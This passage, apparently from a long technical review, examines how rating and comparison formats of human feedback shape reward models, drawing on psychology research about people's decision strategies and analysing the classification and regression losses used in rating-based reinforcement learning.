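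Seeing two answers together may make people focus on how they differ, while seeing one answer may make them check it against the instruction. The example can't establish this, because different people did the comparing and the scoring. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people score denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare. The explanations suggest that raters can attend to different qualities in the two formats, but they give no general rule about which quality goes with which format.

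The format also affected which system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores, with a regression loss, and another on its comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each reward model then chose the best of Alpaca-7B's 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both scores and comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate.

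| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By scoring them | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The model trained on comparisons was clearly ahead when people compared answers, but slightly behind when they scored them. The experiment shows that its lead depended on how people measured it, but the 0.7-point difference in scores on 553 instructions is too small to count as a real reversal.

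In a further test, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss. The model trained on the original comparisons still had a higher win rate when the judge compared answers (47.3% against 45%) and a lower one when the judge scored them (42% against 46%). Since the loss was the same, this suggests that the labels caused the difference. But GPT-3.5-Turbo both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the test may partly reflect how consistently it judges within each format.

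### Errors that one overall score hides

An overall judgement doesn't show which faults people noticed, even when they agree on it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, using 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, such as refusing a reasonable request, making a false statement or misrepresenting the source material.

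The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less, even though they can do more harm to someone who relies on the answer. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the study provides little evidence about their effect.

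People may not mind factual errors much, or they may not notice them, and either could explain why these errors have a small effect. A second experiment supports the latter explanation. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone and had crowdworkers look for errors in the results. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. Assertive texts also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more confident.

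Asking about errors separately would therefore capture only part of what an overall score misses. The answers to separate questions also influence one another. The researchers included some texts from a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less true, and crowdworkers marked these as less factual too. People apparently find more wrong with an answer they dislike, so a second label from the same person may repeat some of the bias in the first.

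Better information can make annotators' labels more useful, even if the kind of label stays the same. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators compared answers under three conditions. When they saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels improved a reward model's test score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and notes about the task raised the gain to 1.1 points. Also letting them check the answers with search engines and strong language models raised it to 3.2 points. With this help, the annotators presumably based their judgements on facts they would otherwise have missed.

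### What more labels can fix

Collecting more labels reduces random error. If each rater independently picks the better answer 73% of the time, a majority of three raters will be right 82% of the time, and a majority of nine will be right 93% of the time.

More labels do not help with a systematic error. If something about side-by-side comparison leads 60% of people to prefer the worse answer, a majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73%. The same applies to scores. If a format adds a fixed error $b$ to the score of an answer, and each rater adds random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ scores is

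$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first. A rater's harshness can belong to either term. If the developer assigns answers to raters at random, harshness averages out as the number of raters grows. If the same harsh rater always scores the medical answers, the harshness remains.

It is hard to tell how much of the inconsistency in *Peering Through Preferences* came from the format. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's comparison matched the majority view of three others who had used the same format. Counting half a point when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Agreement between ratings and rankings, scored the same way, was 63.1%, so the two formats agreed about as well as people within one format did. But the comparison between formats used the combined judgements of three people on both sides, and these contain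 less random error than one person's judgement. They should therefore have agreed more than this if the formats measured the same thing, so the format may have had some effect.

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. Repeating such a test in two formats with the same people would separate the two kinds of error. If people agreed with themselves less often between formats than within each one, the format would be systematically affecting their choices.

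Recent studies find that language models acting as judges give different judgements in different formats. *TrustJudge* reports that an answer with a lower score can win a direct comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features to answers that the judge liked but did not make the answers better. These features reversed about 35% of comparisons, compared with 9% of absolute scores. Because the features push the judge in a known direction, asking the same judge more often would not remove the error. People may be less easily distracted by such features, or may be distracted by other things.

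However, inconsistency does not always do much harm. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), also about language models as judges, argues that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering the correct ranking. This fits Bansal and colleagues' data, in which inconsistent pairs had smaller score differences. Ranking two nearly equal answers in the wrong order does little harm, but this reasoning does not apply to factual errors that raters miss in a confident answer.

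In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider when disagreement between people is random. They argue that averaging works if people understand the question the same way, have stable views about it, and can express those views in the format. Judgements about clear differences in quality often meet these conditions, while judgements about values often do not. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would mostly cancel out in a large group, so a shift of this size suggests the inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction. They may also have held different views from the others, in which case removing them removed real disagreement.

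Repeat tests can also miss differences in how raters interpret a question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that each can be consistent every time they are asked. Averaging their answers then mixes two different judgements, and the result depends on how many raters of each kind the developer happened to hire.

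## Do people judge by several strategies?

Wu and colleagues claim that a single person combines several strategies when judging. This is a stronger claim than that raters differ from one another, since two raters who take "helpful" to mean different things may still each use one fixed procedure. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly by watching people choose between gambles, companies or consumer goods. They have good evidence that the way people decide changes with the situation, but they disagree about whether people switch between separate strategies or adjust a single one. They have also mostly studied strategies other than the two Wu and colleagues have in mind.

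### One choice, two strategies

Suppose a rater choosing between two answers to a factual question considers four features, which psychologists call cues. A cue's validity is how often it points to the better answer when the two answers differ on it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Cue | Validity | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures are correct | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| It covers the whole question | 0.70 | No | Yes |
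| It is well organised | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| It gives an example | 0.60 | No | Yes |

*The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) describes two strategies that lead to different choices here. The weighted additive strategy adds up the validities of the cues each answer has. Answer A gets 0.80 and answer B gets 1.95, so the rater picks B. The take-the-best strategy checks the cues from most to least valid and decides on the first one that separates the answers. The first cue is correct figures, which only A has, so the rater picks A without checking the other three.

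These strategies differ in which features affect the judgement, not in how the rater reports it. Someone who weighs everything can report a preference, a category or a score, and so can someone who goes by the figures alone. So even conclusive evidence that people switch between these two strategies would not show that they classify and estimate a quantity at the same time, which is what Wu and colleagues propose.

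A reward model can reproduce either strategy on its own. If it gives the four cues weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, A scores 8 and B scores 7, and no combination of lesser cues can outweigh a better one. If it uses the validities as weights, B scores higher. But a single fixed reward can't rank A first when the rater is in a hurry and B first when the rater has time.

A single reward can't represent some strategies, even if the rater always uses the same one. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) describes a rule, credited to Amos Tversky, that compares options on one feature and moves to the next if the difference is too small to notice. Suppose 90% of the claims in answer X are correct, 87% in Y and 84% in Z, while Z is the clearest and X the least clear. A rater who compares accuracy first, and clarity only when accuracy differs by less than 5 percentage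 points, will prefer Y to X and Z to Y because they are clearer, but X to Z because it is more accurate. A single reward can't reproduce these preferences, because it would have to score Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z.

### Effort, accuracy and time

Payne and colleagues propose that people change strategy as a compromise between effort and accuracy. To measure effort, they broke each strategy into mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted the steps. To measure accuracy, they used a scale on which choosing at random scores 0 and the weighted additive strategy scores 1. They then had a computer apply ten strategies to thousands of randomly generated choice problems.

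Simple strategies were often nearly as accurate as the full calculation and took much less work. When some features mattered far more than others, choosing the option that was best on the most important feature was about 90% as accurate and took about 40% of the steps. When the features had similar weights, adding them up without weights was 89% as accurate for about half the effort, provided that some options were plainly inferior to others. No simple strategy was best in every situation, so a person who wants good results for little effort has a reason to use different ones in different situations.

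Time limits changed the ranking of the strategies. With only 50 steps allowed, the accuracy of the weighted additive strategy fell as low as 0.2 in one type of problem, because it could run out of time before it had examined every option. The accuracy of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. This strategy drops every option that misses a cutoff on the most important feature, then repeats this for the next feature. It was the most accurate strategy under the tightest limit in three of the four types of problem.

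Payne and colleagues then checked whether people adapt in the same way. Sixteen students each made 40 choices, half of them with a limit of 15 seconds. Each choice was between four gambles, with their payoffs and probabilities hidden behind boxes on a screen. Students had to move the mouse into a box to read it, so the computer could record what they looked at and in what order.

Under the time limit, the students opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most probable outcome. A person could do all of this without changing strategy, by carrying out the same procedure faster or cutting it short. The order of the search is better evidence of a change in strategy. Payne and colleagues scored it from −1, for someone who always compares the options on one feature before moving to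 the next, to +1, for someone who always finishes with one option before looking at another. The time limit moved the average from −0.22 to −0.28, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

The type of gamble had a much larger effect. The average was −0.12 when the outcomes had similar probabilities and −0.37 when the probabilities differed widely. In the simulations, this change affected how accurate the shortcuts were but not how much effort they took. So the students apparently changed how they searched because a different method had become more accurate, not just to save work. The sample of sixteen students was small, but each faced every condition, so differences between people can't explain the shift.

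### The adaptive toolbox

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their research group published the best-known version of the idea that people use several strategies in 1999. They compared the mind to a mechanic's toolbox, with simple tools for particular jobs instead of one general method. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein had already shown in simulations that one of these tools, take-the-best, could match and sometimes slightly beat more complicated methods at judging which of two cities has more inhabitants.

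A strategy can succeed in a simulation without people using it. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, review experiments with a stock market game, in which players predicted which of two companies would do better and could pay to uncover facts about them. The extra facts were worth their cost in only some versions of the game. Across 11 conditions, the share of people whose choices fitted take-the-best rose with the strategy's payoff (a correlation of 0.83). But in every condition, a substantial minority used the less suitable strategy. None of the 15 personality traits the researchers tested explained who preferred which strategy.

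New players also tended to start by gathering a lot of information and weighing all of it, perhaps because that felt safer, and had to learn what they could ignore. Some never did. In one experiment, 38% of the players kept paying for a useless cue. Bröder and Newell conclude that simple strategies are probably not the default, at least when information is easy to get.

They also question the assumption that weighing everything is hard work. In their reading of the evidence, factors such as mental load mostly affect how people choose a strategy and have less effect on how well they carry it out. If so, a tired rater may still be able to weigh several features but may not stop to consider whether the task calls for it.

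*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* offers a reason why people might use both take-the-best and the weighted additive strategy. Its method automatically searches for strategies that make the best use of limited mental effort, and it found both. This supports the claim that both are sensible in the right conditions. The study separately tested what people do in those conditions, with more than 2,300 participants.

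### Learning which strategy to use

If people have several strategies, something must select one. Comparing the costs and benefits of each strategy in advance would itself require a strategy, and so on without end. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, avoid this regress by treating the selection as trial and error. A person has an expectation $q(i)$ for each strategy $i$ and picks strategies in proportion to these expectations:

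$$P_t(i) = \frac{q_t(i)}{\sum_j q_t(j)}.$$

If the person uses strategy $i$ and it earns a payoff $r$, the theory adds $r$ to $q(i)$ and leaves the expectations of the other strategies unchanged. It also allows for slips, in which a person selects a strategy but fails to follow it.

Rieskamp tested this theory on an earlier experiment by Ben Newell and colleagues, in which 24 people made 180 predictions about pairs of shares. They earned 7 pence for each correct prediction and paid 1 penny for each of up to six cues. On each prediction, someone who bought all six cues would keep at most 1 penny, while someone who bought none and guessed would earn 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who worked this out beforehand would have bought very few cues from the start.

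The fitted model implied that most of them did not. On average, they began with a 59% chance of using the weighted additive strategy and a 41% chance of using take-the-best. With the average fitted values, the expectation started at about 74 pence for the weighted additive strategy and 52 pence for take-the-best. Ten correct predictions with take-the-best, each earning 6 pence after the cost of one cue, would raise its expectation to 112 pence and the chance of using it to 60%. By the end of the experiment, Newell and colleagues classed 11 people as using take-the-best and 9 as weighing the evidence. The remaining 4 seemed to be guessing.

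The model assigned an average probability of 0.71 to people's actual choices, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. This result is useful but leaves much unexplained. Rieskamp also warns that researchers cannot observe a strategy and have to infer it from what people look at and choose. A model without any strategies might fit the same behaviour better.

People can also keep using a learned strategy after it stops working well. Bröder and Newell describe players who had become used to one version of the stock market game before the researchers changed the payoffs. Most of them kept their old strategy, and a hint about the change hardly helped. People new to the game adapted much better to the same conditions.

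### The question can change the answer

More evidence comes from asking people about the same options in two ways. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had 173 students choose between pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. Each pair had one bet with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

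The students later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, so carelessness can't explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the odds, while people who choose give the odds more weight.

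Seeing options together or apart can have a similar effect. Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the larger one. When people saw only one dictionary, they offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the larger one. Hsee argues that this happens because hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, whereas a torn cover looks bad by itself.

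Both experiments make it unlikely that people hold a fixed value for each option and simply report it. The conflicts between annotators' ratings and rankings may be the same phenomenon. The experiments are weaker evidence that people use several strategies, because a single weighing procedure could produce both reversals if the question, or the presence of another option, changed the weights. Hsee's explanation doesn't require a change of strategy, because the people who saw both dictionaries had information that the others lacked.

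### One process with a movable threshold

Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins, and separately Ben Newell, proposed that apparent changes of strategy come from a single process. As Bröder and Newell describe this view, a person collects evidence until one option is ahead by some threshold. The threshold can vary, and raising it turns quick decisions on little information into long searches.

In the choice between answers A and B, for example, one procedure can give either answer, depending on a single adjustable threshold. Suppose the rater goes through the cues in order, adding each cue's validity when it favours A and subtracting it when it favours B. The running total is 0.80 after the first cue, then 0.10, −0.55 and −1.15. A rater who stops when the total reaches 0.5 in either direction stops after the first cue and picks A, as take-the-best would. A rater who needs a lead of 1 reads all four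 cues and picks B, as the weighted additive strategy would.

In 2007, Newell and two colleagues compared a model of this kind with the separate strategies and preferred the threshold model, even after counting its extra complexity against it. Bröder and Newell still thought the available data could not show which account was right, because researchers can redescribe almost any switch of strategy as a shift in the threshold, or the reverse. In the share-prediction experiment, for instance, a third of the people always stopped buying cues once they found one that separated the companies, and the rest stopped there about 70% of the time. The second group may have been alternating between two strategies, or their threshold may have drifted.

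This dispute matters less for reward learning than for psychology. If time pressure lowers the threshold, the rater still prefers A when hurried and B when not, and a single fixed reward still can't represent both preferences. The threshold account would mainly make the problem easier to model, since a developer would have to estimate one varying number instead of a set of strategies.

The other single-process account concerns ratings, so it bears directly on the work of Wu and colleagues. On this account, a person who rates a clip senses its quality as one quantity, with some noise, and uses boundaries to divide that quantity into categories. The ordered logit is a precise version of this idea. Suppose the clip feels like a 3.6, and the person's boundary between "bad" and "good" is 3.0. The person can call the clip good and also sense that it is 0.6 above the boundary. Both judgements come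 from the same quantity, so the fact that people can make both is no evidence that they carry out two tasks.

Evidence for two tasks would have to come from cases where the reports conflict. If people called clip X "good" more often than clip Y, but gave Y the higher average score, that would be hard to explain with a single quantity, unless people were much less certain about one clip than the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic found this kind of conflict between choices and prices, but supporting Wu and colleagues' claim would require one between categories and distances.

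### What large datasets add

Most of these experiments had between a dozen and a few hundred participants, and the influential studies of gambles used at most a few hundred different problems. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to find the best version of each type of theory, then tested it on problems not used to fit it. The table shows the share of problems on which each version predicted the majority's choice.

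| Type of theory | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility: people value money subjectively | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory: they also distort probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network that sees both gambles | 84.8% |

Peterson and colleagues based the mixture on the hypothesis that people use different strategies for different problems. It contains two formulas for valuing money, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two for handling probabilities, one of which exaggerates small chances. Two networks take both gambles as input and set how much each formula counts. When one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model uses a fixed probability instead.

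The table shows a small gain over prospect theory, using a measure that ignores how large each majority was. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) also report the squared error in the predicted percentages, which was 0.0113 for the mixture and 0.0204 for the improved prospect theory. The mixture predicted about as well as the unconstrained network, and a psychologist can inspect the mixture's parts.

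This is the best large-scale support for several strategies, but it has limits. Peterson and colleagues fitted the model mainly to percentages pooled over many people. If 70% choose a gamble, each person may be choosing it 70% of the time, or 70% of people may always choose it. When they adjusted the model to individuals, its error was 0.058, against 0.063 for prospect theory, a much smaller advantage than on the pooled data. The model also blends its formulas in continuous proportions, and the formulas describe how much people value a gamble, not how they arrive at that value. Peterson and colleagues leave turning the model into a theory of mental processes to future work.

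A model can predict people's judgements accurately without explaining them. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) illustrates this with a result from computer science. Suppose a person accepts a car if it has enough of the features they care about. A rule that marks which features count would be easy to understand, but finding one from examples can be intractable in general. A rule that lets each feature have any weight is quick to find and can predict just as well, but it need not reveal which features the person used. Likewise, a reward model that predicts ratings well need not reveal what the raters based them on.

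Zhu and colleagues rewarded a language model for predicting the percentages in the gambling data after writing out its reasoning, which mostly mentioned expected values and aversion to risk. The same model trained to give the percentages without any reasoning predicted them equally well, so writing out the reasoning did not improve the predictions. When the researchers replaced the human choices with those of a program that always maximised expected value, the reasoning adapted but still sometimes mentioned aversion to risk. The model may partly have been repeating ideas about psychology from the text it was first trained on.

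Research on learning from rewards suggests that people use several processes at once. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 862 people repeatedly chose among four options whose payoffs drifted. The best standard model, which keeps a running estimate of each option's value and adds a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, predicted 60.6% of choices. Replacing its equations with flexible networks raised this only to 60.8%. Letting the model take the other options into account raised it to 65.4%, and giving it a richer memory of past events raised it to 68.3%, which matched an unconstrained network.

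The successful model still has separate parts for past rewards and past actions, and adds their outputs to produce each choice. People in this model therefore don't alternate between strategies, which is closer to what Wu and colleagues mean by combining them. Anne Collins has also argued, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, that working memory and habit together can account for behaviour that researchers usually attribute to reward learning. However, neither study involved judging someone else's performance, and neither combination consists of a category and a score.

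### From gambles to answers and video clips

The laboratory tasks differ from a rater's work in ways that could make strategies matter more or less. In the stock market game, the cues are labelled, and a player can read one in a fraction of a second. Someone judging an answer has to find the cues, and checking a single figure may take several minutes. Bröder and Newell found that people preferred to weigh everything when information was easy to obtain, so this preference may not carry over to raters. The effects of time pressure probably do carry over. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent three to five seconds on a pair of clips, while Payne and colleagues' students, when free to take their time, spent about 26 seconds reading the boxes for one choice. A short clip may need less study than four gambles, but the contractors can't have weighed very much information.

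Raters also rarely find out whether they were right. In Rieskamp and Otto's theory, people come to prefer better strategies because those strategies bring greater rewards. A rater who is paid the same for every label gets no such feedback about quality, and may learn only that quick judgements earn more per hour. Developers who check labels against those of experts do provide feedback, but it rewards whichever strategy best reproduces the experts' labels. The experiments on routines suggest that raters may keep their old strategy when they move to a new project, even when the instructions have changed.

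The evidence about texts is only suggestive. Raters in the study by Bansal and colleagues may have changed strategy with the format, and raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues may have used a confident tone as a shortcut for accuracy. But neither study recorded what people read before they judged, so neither can show whether they changed strategy or noticed different things.

An experiment in the style of Payne and colleagues could do so. The same raters would judge pairs of answers with and without a time limit, while an eye tracker recorded which passages they read and in what order. Some pairs would be like A and B, where A has the facts right and B is better in every lesser respect. If hurried raters read less and chose A more often, they would be relying on their best cue. If they chose B more often, they would be judging by what is quick to see, such as organisation and length,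 and a reward model trained on their labels would learn to value those features over correct figures. To test the claim of Wu and colleagues too, the raters would have to sort each answer into a category and score its distance from their standard, so that the researchers could look for answers where the category and the score disagree.

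## Can one rating be learned as both a category and a quantity?

Wu and colleagues apply both a classification loss and a regression loss to each rating. The classification loss comes from the method introduced in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper by largely the same group. What the regression loss can add depends on what that method's classifier already does.

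### How the classifier gets from a reward to a rating

In rating-based reinforcement learning, a person watches one segment at a time and puts it into one of $n$ classes, numbered from 0 (the worst) to $n-1$ (the best). The reward model predicts a reward for every step of the segment $x$, and these rewards sum to the segment's return, $\hat R(x)$. The method computes the class probabilities from that one number, so the model has no separate output for each class.

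It first rescales the returns of all the rated segments, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde R(x) = \frac{\hat R(x) - \min \hat R}{\max \hat R - \min \hat R}.$$

The method then divides the range from 0 to 1 into classes, placing the boundaries so that each class holds as many segments as the person put there. Suppose someone rates ten segments and calls five bad, three fair and two good. The method sorts the ten from lowest to highest predicted return and puts one boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth, and another halfway between the eighth and ninth. Each class now holds the right number of segments, but some segments may be in the wrong class. One that the person called good may still have one of the five lowest predicted returns, and training has to raise it. The boundaries also adapt to the rater, so a harsh person who calls nine segments out of ten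 bad gets a higher upper boundary for the bad class.

Finally, the method computes a probability for each class. If class $i$ lies between the boundaries $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$, then

$$Q_i(x) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R(x) - B_i)(\tilde R(x) - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R(x) - B_j)(\tilde R(x) - B_{j+1})}}.$$

The exponent is positive when the return lies inside the class and negative when it lies outside, so the class containing the return gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the probabilities change with the return. With four classes of equal width and a return at the top of the scale, a $k$ of 30 gives the top class a probability of 98%, while a $k$ of 1 gives it only 33%. The reward model trains on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log Q_y$, where $y$ is the class the person chose.

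### Twenty people, two classes

White and colleagues tested the method on 20 people who were new to the tasks. Each person trained a simulated robot twice, once with ratings and once with comparisons, in random order. Seven taught the Cheetah robot to run, seven taught Swimmer to swim, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each session lasted 30 minutes and used clips of one to two seconds. The method allows any number of rating classes, but this study used only two.

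The participants gave about 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took around 60% longer. But each comparison covers two clips, so people got through 17.4 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. With two classes, a rating conveys at most one bit of information, the same as a comparison without ties. The study shows that people can produce labels faster by rating, but it didn't test whether ratings with more classes are more informative.

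In questionnaires, the participants said that comparisons were more demanding than ratings and left them more insecure and discouraged. They also felt they had done the task better with ratings. They were evenly split on which they liked more, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more of a challenge. These answers favour ratings, and earlier claims about the ease of comparisons lacked this kind of measurement. But sorting clips into two classes is about the easiest form of rating. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports a low workload for finer ratings too, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but its participants made no comparisons, so the figure can't show which is easier.

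The policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons in Cheetah, and at least as well in Swimmer. Results varied a lot between people. One Cheetah policy trained on ratings ended with a reward below −10, while most of the others ended above 20. White and colleagues then looked at only the three best participants in each task, and found that the policies trained on ratings consistently did better. This is weak evidence, because they picked those participants after seeing the results. The backflip has no true reward to check against, so they compared videos of the best policies and judged that the one trained on ratings looked more like the backflip they wanted.

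They also varied the number of classes. One of the researchers rated Cheetah clips on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each, and three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. When a program supplied the ratings, more classes helped a walking robot (Walker) but hurt a four-legged one (Quadruped). So no number of classes seems to work best everywhere.

### The classifier already takes order into account

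Wu and colleagues argue that this classifier is not enough on its own because cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes. A rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1, but the loss treats each class independently and penalises only misclassification.

That is true of a plain classifier with a free output for each class. But in the classifier of White and colleagues, all the probabilities come from a single return. Multiplying out the exponents shows what follows from this. The square of the return appears in the exponent of every class, so it cancels, and for two neighbouring classes this leaves

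$$\log \frac{Q_{i+1}(x)}{Q_i(x)} = k\,(B_{i+2} - B_i)\,\big(\tilde R(x) - B_{i+1}\big).$$

For two adjacent classes, the log-odds of the higher one grow in proportion to how far the return lies above the boundary between them. The top class becomes more probable only if the return rises, and a return that starts in the bottom class has to pass through the middle classes to reach the top. The model is closely related to the ordered logit.

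The table shows the effect for a segment that the person put in class 3, the highest of four equal-width classes, with $k = 30$.

| Predicted return | Class it falls in | Probability of class 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 31% | 1.17 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.09% | 7.03 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.0000014% | 18.10 |

The classifier's loss is about 1 for a return in the neighbouring class and about 18 for a return three classes away. So the classifier already penalises distance, and Wu and colleagues' main argument against it doesn't apply to the version they build on. If the second loss helps, it must be for some other reason.

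### What the regression loss adds

The classifier leaves the scale of the rewards open. It uses only rescaled returns, so doubling every return, or adding 100 to each of them, doesn't change its loss at all. Wu and colleagues fix the scale by giving each class a target. For a segment with $T$ steps and a rating of $y$, the target and the loss are

$$R_y = \log\Big(1 + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} y\Big) = \log(1 + \alpha T y), \qquad L_{\text{reg}} = \big(\hat R(x) - R_y\big)^2.$$

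This loss uses the return before rescaling. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 but don't give the segment length. White and colleagues used 50-step segments, which would give the following targets for four classes.

| Class | Target | Gap from the class below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 2 | 3.93 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 0.40 |

Three quarters of the range lies between the two lowest classes. Predicting the target of class 1 for a segment in class 0 gives a loss of 10.6, while predicting the target of class 3 for a segment in class 2 gives a loss of 0.16.

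Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to keep training stable. Their reward model learns from segments that an untrained policy produces, and most of these get low ratings. Distinguishing the worst behaviour from the slightly less bad may well help such a policy most at first. However, the spacing between ratings comes from the researchers' formula, not from how much better people think a 2 is than a 1.

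The spacing of the targets affects what the policy learns. Suppose one policy produces class 3 segments 70% of the time and class 0 segments the other 30%, while another always produces class 1. On an evenly spaced scale, the first averages 2.1 and the second 1, so training would favour the first. With the logarithmic targets, the first averages 3.03 and the second 3.26, so training would favour the second, even though it never produces a good segment. That preference might suit someone who wants a drone to avoid crashing, but probably not someone teaching a robot to do a backflip.

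A fixed regression target also brings back the problem of some raters being harsher than others, which the classifier had partly solved. If a harsh rater gives a segment a 1 and a lenient rater gives it a 2, the classifier can place its boundaries differently for each rater, provided it handles their ratings separately. The regression target is always 3.26 for a 1 and 3.93 for a 2, regardless of the rater.

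A deeper difficulty is that the regression target depends only on the class. Wu and colleagues add the regression loss to capture how far a segment lies from the rater's inner standard, but the target can't contain that distance. A segment that barely counts as good gets the same target as one that is almost very good. The rater may have sensed the difference, but the rating didn't record it, and the regression loss trains the reward model to give both segments the same return.

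The classifier has a milder version of this fault. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* criticises it for pulling every return in a class towards the middle of that class. When the classes have equal width, the formula does this almost exactly for the classes between the bottom and the top. It pulls returns in the top class towards the top of the scale instead. In the four-class example, the loss for that class is 0.14 in the middle and 0.02 at the top. In either case, the classifier pulls returns towards a position that has little to do with how good a particular segment is.

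The two losses can also be lowest at different returns. Suppose a reward model matches the four regression targets perfectly. After rescaling, its returns are 0, 0.75, 0.91 and 1, so the upper classes are crowded together. With $k = 30$, the classifier then assigns a segment in the top class only a 55% probability of belonging to that class. With evenly spaced returns, the probability would be 92%. Training on both losses therefore leads to a compromise that depends on their weights.

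### How the model learns the weights

Wu and colleagues set their weights using a method from *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017). Kendall and colleagues wanted one network to predict, for each pixel in a photograph of a street, how far away it was and what kind of object it belonged to. A distance error and a classification error have no common unit, and the network did much better with some weights than with others. Testing each choice of weights by hand often took days, so they looked for a way to learn the weights during training.

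They started from a model of noise. Suppose the true distance $y$ equals the network's prediction $f$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\lambda$. Leaving out a constant, minus the logarithm of the probability of $y$ is

$$\frac{(y - f)^2}{2\lambda^2} + \log \lambda.$$

A large $\lambda$ makes the errors on that task count for less. The term $\log\lambda$ stops the network from making $\lambda$ so large that it ignores the task. For classification, Kendall and colleagues divide the network's outputs by $\lambda^2$ before applying the softmax function. With an approximation that becomes exact at $\lambda = 1$, they get the cross-entropy loss divided by $\lambda^2$, plus the same $\log \lambda$. Wu and colleagues put a 2 in the denominator here as well, so their full loss is

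$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_c^2} + \log \lambda_c + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_r^2} + \log \lambda_r.$$

(These $\lambda$s have nothing to do with the penalty weight in DPO.)

It is easy to work out where the weights end up. Take one task with loss $L_i$ and set the derivative with respect to its $\lambda$ to zero:

$$-\frac{L_i}{\lambda^3} + \frac{1}{\lambda} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda^2 = L_i.$$

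Putting this back into the formula, the task contributes $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \log L_i$, and the two tasks together give

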